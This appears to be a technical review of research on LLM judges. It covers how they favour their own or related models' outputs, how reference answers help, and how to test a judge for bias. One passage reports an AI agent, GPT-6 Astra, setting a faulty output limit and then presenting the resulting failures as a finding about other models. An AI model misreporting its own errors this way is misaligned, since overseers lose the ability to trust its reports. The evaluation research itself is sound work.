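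The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared models with one another, while Lin and colleagues found weak correlations across questions within a single model. The judge in Chen, Wei and colleagues chose between its own answer and another model's, without reasoning first. The judge in Lin and colleagues reasoned about a single answer from another model, which is closer to checking a weaker generator's specification. Both studies support choosing a judge that is good at the task, but neither supports choosing one by size alone. Llama 3.1 405B accepted more wrong answers than Gemma 3 27B, both on questions it could answer and on those it couldn't.

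### Giving the judge a reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026) examines how well judges grade questions they can't answer. Human experts marked models' answers to finance, accounting and some MT-Bench questions as "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not sure". Without a reference answer, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Reference answers written by experts largely solved the problem. A team with good references may therefore be able to use a less capable judge than a team with none.

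The human labels show that some of these answers are hard to mark. One GPT-4o answer, from a conversation about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, has one "Incorrect" label and two "Not sure" labels. A judge can't match the experts' verdict on an item like this because they haven't agreed on one.

Other models can also write the references. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), supplying a reference raised average agreement between pairs of judges, drawn from 11 open-source models, from 76.6% to 81.4%. The gain was smallest, at two points, on the adversarial part of a benchmark called LLMBar. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since a wrong reference could lead every judge to the same wrong verdict. Using references from several leading models raised average accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with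 three and 82.3% with five, so one good reference provides most of the benefit.

This suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which the strongest model writes one reference specification for each request and a cheaper judge compares every draft with it. The reference would need careful checking, because if it left out a condition, the judge might miss the same omission in every draft. The judge would also have to tolerate harmless differences, which GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed to do when they rejected formulas because of differences in names.

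If no better reference is available, the judge can use its own answer. Lin and colleagues had each judge solve the problem first and then compare the answer with its own solution, much as Zheng and colleagues had done with GPT-4. The partial correlation between answering and judging rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 results were now above 0.5. Some of this rise is automatic, since a judge that compares answers with its own will be right when its own is right and wrong when it isn't. More importantly, verdicts on MMLU Pro improved for judges that could answer more than half the questions. A weaker judge can get worse with this method, because it will reject correct answers that differ from its own wrong one.

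### Three findings on strength and fairness

Three studies of how self-preference varies with model strength measured different things and reached different results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favour themselves more when they are wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found less self-preference in larger models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent relationship across 20 models.

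| Study | What it measures | How it decides which answer is better | Result for stronger or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | How often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one | Answer keys and program tests | More self-preference |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | How much more often the judge's own answers win under that judge than they should | Combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | Less self-preference |
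| Yang and colleagues | How often a judge picks its own answer from a pair of equal quality, minus a baseline | Scores from GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro | No consistent relationship |

Qwen2.5-72B was the most capable judge in the first study. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on facts. Over all comparisons, it chose its own answer only 55% of the time on mathematics and 52% on facts. The pattern was weaker for code, though the larger models still chose their own wrong programs in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

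Something other than favouritism could explain this result. The questions a strong model gets wrong are fewer and harder, so each judge in this test faced a different set of questions. A judge that misunderstood a problem while solving it may also misunderstand it while judging, and would then prefer the same wrong answer from any model. Separating these explanations would require showing the judge the same mistake in an answer it didn't write.

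The result still matters for a separate judge, which has no draft in the comparison. If a strong judge tends to stick to its own misreading of a request, it will pass a draft with the same misreading.

### When a weak judge looks biased

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the win rate a judge gives its own answers with the win rate that three other models give the same answers. The difference is their measure of self-preference. In symbols, it is the average of

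σ(δ + b) − σ(δ),

where δ is the true quality lead of the judge's answer, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is a function that turns a lead into a probability of winning. In a check on 100 questions, the combined verdict of the three models matched human annotators 74% of the time.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B general requests from AlpacaEval and had them compare their answers. The smaller model overstated its own win rate by 21.6 percentage points and the larger one by 0.4. The researchers then compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model with 0.5 billion parameters overstated its win rate by 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion by only 2.1.

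A judge can get a high score on this measure without favouring itself, so these results don't clearly show that larger judges are fairer. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time. If the model judges by tossing a coin, its answers will win 50% of the time, an excess of 42 points, which is about what the smallest Qwen model scored. Coin tossing would lower the win rate of a model whose answers deserve to win most of the time. The measure therefore mixes self-preference with poor judgment, which makes weak models look more biased than strong ones.

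A strong model's bias may also have little effect on its choices when its own answers are much better. If two answers are equally good, a bias of b = 0.5 raises the judge's chance of picking its own answer from 50% to 62%. If the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises that chance only from 95% to 97%.

An invented example shows how the first two studies can both be right. Suppose a strong judge and a weak one each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 disputed questions. The strong judge's answer is right on 95, and it chooses its own answer on all of those and on four of the other five. The weak judge's answer is right on 30, and it chooses its own on 20 of those and on 35 of the other 70. When its own answer is wrong, the strong judge still chooses it 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the weak judge. But the strong judge overstates its own win rate by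 only four percentage points (99 instead of 95), while the weak one overstates its own by 25 (55 instead of 30). The strong judge also makes only four wrong choices, compared with 45 for the weak judge.

The studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often if they were models trained to reason at length. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested one of the same reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on AlpacaEval and found an excess of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model. The difference is small and may reflect the task. Working through a mathematics problem can reveal a mistake, but many AlpacaEval requests have no single right answer. Specifications fall between the two, because a judge can work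 through an example but may still misread the request.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues tried to separate bias from ability by looking only at answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and counted two answers to the same request as equal if their averages differed by at most 0.25.

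Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. For the baseline, the same model judged pairs of equal answers written by two other models. The researchers named one answer in each pair the target, and ρ₀ is the share of pairs in which the model chose the target both times. The bias score is

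β = ρ − ρ₀.

β is positive when the model picks its own answers more often than the baseline and negative when it picks them less often. The table gives the highest and lowest scores and four others. Its last column shows how often the model picked the better answer in 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Chose its own answer (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias (β) | Picked the clearly better answer |
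|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 | 85% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Grok-3-Mini, GLM-4.5-Air and two versions of Qwen3-235B. Nine significantly favoured other models' answers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hunyuan-A13B, three Kimi models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Nemo and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Llama-3.2-3B showed no significant bias.

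Neither a model's judging ability nor the average quality of its answers clearly predicted its bias towards itself. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at picking the clearly better answer and also had the largest bias. But the test of judging ability was too coarse to rule out a modest relationship. The 13 models that passed the 80% threshold all scored between 81% and 87%, and with 100 pairs each, chance alone can easily produce differences of four points.

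Some of the other scores on that test are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, two capable reasoning models, scored 55% and 51%, little better than guessing. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may have suited them badly. Yang and colleagues rightly attach little meaning to the bias scores of models below the threshold. Their breakdown by type of task also needs caution, because one model's figures are very hard to reconcile. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 has an overall bias of 0.124, but scores of 0.336, 0.466 and 0.540 on three types of task that make up 86% of the requests.

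A more basic problem is that scores from two other models determine which answers count as equal in quality. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest gap allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges accuracy better than the two scoring models, some of the choices counted as bias against itself may have been justified.

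The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest when they say it cancels a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. By their definition, every pair of other models' answers counts twice in the baseline, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two counts as a success, whichever answer it prefers. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and it can never exceed 0.5.

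A judge that always prefers the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer every time and score 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, even if it would treat an equally long answer from another model the same way. LongCat-Flash-Chat may favour its own work, or it may favour a style that it happens to write in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may favour a style that it doesn't use. Either effect distorts a comparison of two generators, but only a judge's bias towards its own work is self-preference in the strict sense.

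The most useful lesson for choosing a judge may be that an upgrade can change its preferences without changing its measured ability. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two releases of one model with the same number of parameters, each picked the clearly better answer 82% of the time, but the older release had a bias of 0.024 and the newer one 0.226. A result for one release may therefore not hold for the next. Yang and colleagues also reduced the bias by splitting the verdict into separate questions, which doesn't require a stronger judge.

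### The strongest current models

Most of these judges are at least one generation old, but even the strongest current models fall short on some of the work a judge might have to mark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the top scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

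An earlier round of the tests produced mistakes that would also matter in a judge. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. A model that mistakes clutter for thoroughness will do so both when it draws a chart and when it compares two. If it then preferred its own chart, the cause would be poor taste, and replacing it with another model that had the same taste wouldn't help.

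### Choosing a judge for a particular task

Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing how well a model performs a task before using it as a judge for that task. General rankings are a poor substitute, since even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short on Epoch's own work. A team can ask each candidate judge to draft specifications for requests that already have executable tests. This requires no new human labels and rules out candidates that can't do the task. A judge should at least be more accurate than the generator, since one that isn't can never reduce the number of gold labels needed to measure the generator's performance by more than half.

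A model that writes good drafts may still miss someone else's mistakes, so the team should also give each candidate a set of drafts that have failed the tests and count how many it accepts. The set has to be fairly large, because with 50 faulty drafts, a measured false-acceptance rate of 25% has a standard error of about six points, and a ten-point difference between two judges could easily be due to chance. The team should also include correct drafts to measure how often each candidate wrongly rejects them.

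If two candidates perform about equally well, the cheaper one is usually the better choice. The money saved can pay for reference specifications or more gold labels, which have better-established benefits than a larger judge.

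## Testing a judge for favouritism

A judge that catches most errors in a mixed set of drafts may still be more lenient with drafts from its own model family. A team that compares generators has to test for this separately.

A test for favouritism should compare how often the judge chooses its own answers over a rival's with how often its answers are better. The first count alone can't show bias, because the judge's answers may be better. A judge that chooses its own answer in 80 of 100 pairs is fair if its answer is better in those 80, and biased if it is better in only 60 of them. A judge that chooses its own answer in just 40 pairs is still heavily biased if its answer is better in only 20 of them.

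To find favouritism, a tester must compare the count with something else, such as an unrelated judge's verdicts on the same answers or the same judge's verdicts on equally bad answers from other sources. Besides the equal-quality pairs Yang and colleagues used, four tests offer such a comparison, and each needs different data.

### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and answers to 194 general requests. For each request, every judge compared the answers from each pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

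An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. If the judge named a different winner when the order changed, both answers got 0.5. Let P(j, c) be the average that the judge from family j gave to the answers of family c. A tester might first compare a judge's support for its own family, f, with its support for the other three:

naive score = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other families c.

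A judge's naive score is what it gives its own family's answers minus what it gives other families' answers on average, so it doesn't separate favouritism from differences in answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the others 0.460, a naive score of 0.160, which makes it look strongly biased. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a naive score of −0.004, which makes it look fair. However, the judges as a group ranked Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest, so even a fair Qwen judge would score Qwen's answers above the others, and a fair Yi judge would score Yi's below them.

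Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers the same and change the judge:

lift = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j.

The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average, so Qwen's lift is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. They gave Yi's answers 0.421, so Yi's lift is also 0.076 (0.497 − 0.421).

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Naive score | Lift |
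|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

A little algebra shows why the two measures differ. Write P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc, where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and g_jc is any extra support they get from judge j. The b terms sum to zero over the four families, and the g terms sum to zero for each judge and for each family. The average of the three remaining terms is then minus one third of the term for f, and the two measures become

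naive score = (4/3)(b_f + g_ff) and lift = (4/3) g_ff.

Unlike the lift, the naive score includes the family's general strength. In these data, the naive scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength.

The lift averaged 6.7 percentage points over the four families, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It was 3.9 points on one of the three sources of requests and 7.7 on the other two. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell to 3.7 points.

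The lift somewhat overstates how much each judge favours its own family. When a judge compares two answers, raising one answer's score lowers the other's. Even an unbiased Llama judge would show a positive lift, because the other three judges mark Llama's answers down when comparing them with their own families' answers. If the judges differed only in favouring their own families, the published lifts would mean that the Gemma judge boosts its own family's score by about 7 points, the Qwen and Yi judges by about 6 each, and the Llama judge by only about 1.

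Unstable verdicts push the figure the other way. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. These pairs all count as ties, which hides any preference the judge may have had. On the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because Qwen supplied far more of these pairs than Gemma did.

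The method cancels differences in quality that all the judges recognise, but if Qwen's answers have real merits that only the Qwen judge notices, those merits will raise the lift and look like favouritism. To check for this, Awuni and colleagues took 248 pairs on which two human raters had agreed and added the human verdict to a statistical model of the judges' choices. The family effect didn't shrink (its coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). However, the raters had agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they saw, so the check could easily miss a small difference in quality.

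Each family in this study had a large and a small model, such as Qwen 2.5 72B and 7B. The lift of 6.7 points comes from the large judges, and the small judges had a lift of 4.6. If the small models wrote the answers, the main result would come from larger models checking smaller relatives. Awuni and colleagues don't state which size wrote them. They say that no judge marked its own outputs, which would fit small generators and large judges. But they also repeated the judging with the small models on the same answers, so if the small models had written those answers, they would have been marking their own work. The study is good evidence of family preference, but it doesn't establish whether the large judges were marking smaller models.

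When judges give scores instead of comparing pairs, the tester also has to allow for leniency. Suppose judge A gives A's drafts 8 out of 10 on average and B's drafts 7, while judge B gives both sets 6. A's drafts score two points higher when A is the judge, but B's drafts also score one point higher, so at most one of those two points is favouritism.

Pombal and colleagues made a similar correction on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective rubrics. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdicts of five large judges, then subtracted that judge's average deviation across all generators. After this correction, GPT-5 still overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias towards itself.

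### Counting false acceptances of the judge's own failures

If the outputs have gold labels, the tester can count the judge's mistakes directly. Pombal and colleagues took 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and turned each of their 5,685 tests into a criterion that a program either meets or fails. Twelve models wrote programs, and each model then judged all twelve sets by reading the programs. The researchers ran the programs to get the gold labels.

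Let A(J, G) be the share of failed tests in G's programs that judge J marked as passed. This is the false-acceptance rate for one generator's outputs. The measure of self-preference is the ratio

A(J, J) / average of A(J, G) over the unrelated generators G.

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own failures as with unrelated models' failures. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models stops a generally lenient judge from looking biased. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

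| Judge | Accuracy over all verdicts | Accepted of its own failed tests | Accepted of unrelated models' failed tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

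GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but had by far the highest ratio. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, about 0.5% of the roughly 68,000 results it judged, so wrongly passing 128 of them hardly affected its overall accuracy. The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 accepted very few failures by unrelated models.

The practical effect is smaller than you might expect from a ratio of 20. Those 128 mistakes raised GPT-5's own pass rate by about two percentage points, while its mistakes about unrelated generators raised their pass rates by less than half a point on average. This difference could change the ranking of two closely matched generators. But GPT-5 is still much better at catching errors than Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted more than half of every generator's failures.

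The lowest ratio in the table doesn't identify the best judge either. Qwen3 235B accepted few failures of any kind, but its accuracy was 65%, so it must also have rejected more than 40% of the correct results.

Part of GPT-5's ratio can be explained without favouritism. A strong programmer's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle, so any judge will miss more of them. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges as a group found hard to mark, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

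Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tests that GPT-5 and one other generator had both failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (209 shared failures) and 12.3 compared with Qwen3 235B (247 shared failures). The confidence intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 and 6.5 to 39.0), but both are well above 1.

Even this doesn't prove that GPT-5 favours programs because it wrote them. The ratio measures only how much more often the judge misses its own errors. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and when GPT-5 judges its own program, it may repeat the misreading that led to the mistake.

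The ratio can also mislead when it is based on few failures or when the judge accepts nearly all of them. Pombal and colleagues ran the same test on IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as a ban on commas. GPT-5 accepted 7 of its own 32 failures, for a ratio of 1.5 with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5, which is compatible with anything from a bias against itself to a strong bias in its favour. Gemma 3 4B accepted 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 however biased it was. Reports of the ratio should also give the two acceptance rates and the counts.

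### Adjusting for human ratings

Many outputs can't be tested by running them. For these, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the measure of quality and a regression to look for favouritism. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, their equation is

judge's score = a + d_j + β_j·H + γ_j·own + λ·family + error.

H is the average human rating of the output. The constant a is the same for every judge, d_j measures how lenient judge j is, and β_j measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. The coefficient γ_j is therefore the judge's self-preference, and λ is its family preference.

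They illustrate this with simulated scores in which the judge multiplies the human rating by β = 0.8 and adds γ = 0.25 if the output is its own, with the constants set to zero. If two outputs both have a human rating of 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the other 0.40. A biased judge can still give equal scores when the outputs differ in quality. If its own output has a human rating of 0.30 and the other has 0.61, both score about 0.49, and the judge looks even-handed.

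Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 requests, mostly general questions and summaries. Three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and logical correctness, and the models scored the same answers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated the weaker Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges did not show this family bias.

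These effects were small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But nearly all the average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so bias of this size could decide which of the two came out ahead. For GPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger on logical correctness, the quality closest to what someone checking a specification cares about.

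The weak point is the human ratings. If the raters give nearly everything full marks, their ratings will be equal even when the judge's own answers really are better, and the regression will count the whole difference in the judge's scores as self-preference. Something like this may have happened here. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only 0.28, partly because the ratings were bunched near the top.

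Other shared habits can also distort the result. For example, if a judge likes long answers more than people do and its own answers are short, the regression will understate its bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by adding length to the equation, and the estimates barely changed. They also replaced the human ratings with ratings from another family of models, and the same judges still favoured themselves. These checks make it less likely that a single flaw produced the result, but they can't rule out a difference in quality that neither the human nor the model ratings captured.

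### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Chen, Wei and colleagues did not establish whether Qwen2.5-72B would choose another model's wrong answers over right ones as often as it chose its own wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on reproductions of four earlier studies, including that one.

They began with pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, according to an answer key, program tests or a separate judge. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same reference answer. Let s be the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the reference, averaged over both orders. The measure of self-preference is

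excess = average of [s(judge's own losing answer) − s(another model's losing answer)].

If several other models also lost on the same question, the second term is their average. A judge that merely finds the question hard should treat both losing answers alike, so its excess should be about zero. The table shows eight of the eleven judges on MMLU.

| Judge | Questions it lost | Probability of voting for its own losing answer | Probability of voting for another model's losing answer | Excess, in points |
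|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 123 | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

For every judge with a positive excess, most of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge hadn't written the answer. The remainder was largest in the larger Qwen and Llama models. Qwen2.5 72B also had an excess of 10.3 points on code and 20.0 points on mathematics, though it had lost on only 20 mathematics questions.

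Roytburg and colleagues summarize their results with the figure 89.6% but describe it in two ways. In the abstract, it reads as the share of self-preference contained in the results that remain statistically significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty explains.

The detailed results support the introduction. They show how far the original figure fell for each judge and dataset when the other model's losing answer served as the baseline. The unweighted average fall is 93.5%, or 89.6% without four results on news summaries. The remaining excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 results.

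The 89.6% fall partly reflects how crude the original measure was, so it doesn't show that self-preference almost disappeared. If a judge tossed a coin, the original measure would be 50%, the excess zero and the fall 100%, even though there was no self-preference to begin with. The excess in percentage points is easier to interpret. Across the 50 results behind the 89.6% figure, judges gave their own losing answers an average probability of 39%, and the excess was about 5 points.

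The test depends on finding a fair substitute for the judge's answer. Two answers can lose to the same reference for different reasons, and one may be much more obviously wrong than the other. In the news-summary results, GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by about 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. The substitutes came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better.

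For tasks with definite answers, Roytburg and colleagues tried a stricter match, keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, facts and code, the excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B but stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5 32B. These two models therefore seem to favour something in their own wording or reasoning, apart from the wrong answer.

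When the judge is a separate model, its chance of voting for other models' wrong answers matters more than how much more likely it is to vote for its own. Qwen2.5 72B had a 43% chance of voting for another model's wrong answer to a question that Qwen had also got wrong.

### Large judges marking their smaller relatives

Few studies measure how a large judge marks a smaller model from its own family. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) did so as a side check in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models to write useful comments on short stories, and three larger models chose the better of two sets of comments. The judges were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The generators were the 9-, 8- and 7-billion-parameter models from the same families, both before and after training.

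Their measure follows the same logic as the lift in Awuni and colleagues:

difference = win rate of the small model under its own family's judge − its average win rate under the other two judges,

where a tie counts as half a win. The Gemma judge favoured its smaller relative by 3.80 percentage points, and the Llama judge favoured its relative by 2.63. The Qwen judge was harder on its relative than the other judges were, by 2.78 points. The average of the three is 1.2 points.

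Stahl and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their other results give a sense of scale. Each row in this table is a judge, and each figure compares the win rate that judge gave a small model with the average win rate the other two judges gave it.

| Judge | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
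| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

The largest figure is for the Gemma judge rating Llama's comments unfavourably, and the second largest is for the Llama judge doing the same to Gemma's. Judges from different families differed by several points anyway, so a difference of three or four points in favour of a model from the judge's own family isn't clear evidence of family preference. Many of the comments came from models that had received extra training, which may also matter because it could have made their writing less like that of larger models in the same family.

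The programming results from Pombal and colleagues provide more evidence on this arrangement. They define a family ratio that excludes the judge's own outputs, but the published values appear to include them. Averaging GPT-5's false-acceptance rates for its own failures (38.0%) and for GPT-oss-120B's (6.9%), then dividing by its rate for unrelated models, gives exactly its published family ratio of 11.9. Removing the judge's own outputs from the published ratios gives these approximate rates.

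| Judge | Weaker relatives | Accepted of relatives' failed tests | Accepted of unrelated models' failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 30B and 4B | 10% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B and 4B | 53% | 51% |

All five judges accepted more failures from their relatives than from other models, but these gaps are much smaller than the gap between GPT-5's treatment of its own programs and its treatment of other models' programs. Subtle mistakes again explain some of the remaining difference. GPT-5 accepted about 6% of the failed tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unrelated model that also writes good code, nearly the same as its rate for GPT-oss-120B. On this evidence, a large judge is probably a little more lenient with its smaller relatives than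 with other models, though the difference is usually smaller than that between a good judge and a mediocre one.

### Matching the test to the data

| What the team has | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and outputs from several families, but no gold labels | Keep the outputs the same and compare judges, as Awuni and colleagues did | A real difference in taste counts as favouritism |
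| Gold labels and many failures from both related and unrelated generators | Compare false-acceptance rates, as Pombal and colleagues did | A strong generator's failures are harder for any judge to spot |
| Human ratings of open-ended outputs | Regression, as in Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Noisy ratings can make a fair judge look biased |
| Gold labels and several models' failures on the same requests | Replace one failure with another, as Roytburg and colleagues did | The substitute may be more obviously wrong |

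When specifications have executable tests, the most direct way to test a judge for favouritism is to compare false-acceptance rates. The team gives the judge faulty drafts from a related generator and an unrelated one, preferably for requests that both generators got wrong, and counts how many of each the judge accepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 35%, the team needs about 330 faulty drafts from each generator. GPT-5.3-Codex produced only 191 faulty drafts in all of Verus-SpecGym, so a small team can often detect only a large bias.

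It also helps to run an unrelated judge on the same drafts. Suppose the related judge accepts 35% of its relative's faulty drafts and 25% of the other generator's, a gap of ten points. If the unrelated judge accepts 33% and 25%, the gap is mostly due to the relative's mistakes being harder to see, and family preference accounts for about two points. If the unrelated judge accepts 25% of both, the whole gap is specific to the related judge, either because it favours its relative's work or because the two models make the same errors.

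## Choosing between a related and an unrelated judge

A related judge may pass a faulty draft because it misreads the request in the same way as the generator. Hiding the author's name may reduce favouritism, but it can't correct this error, because the judge would pass the same draft whoever had written it.

### Missing an error without favouring anyone

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. The model acting as judge never read the other models' answers, so it could not recognise or prefer a style. Each judge still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

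Simple counting explains this. The judge's overstatement of a generator's accuracy is

(share of questions where both choose the same wrong answer) − (share where the generator is right and the judge is wrong).

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the generator gets 40 wrong and the judge gets 20 wrong, including 15 that the generator also gets wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge marks 9 of the generator's wrong answers as correct and 5 of its correct answers as wrong, so the measured accuracy is 64% instead of 60%. If a more closely related judge chose the same wrong answer on 12 of the 15, the measured accuracy would be 67%.

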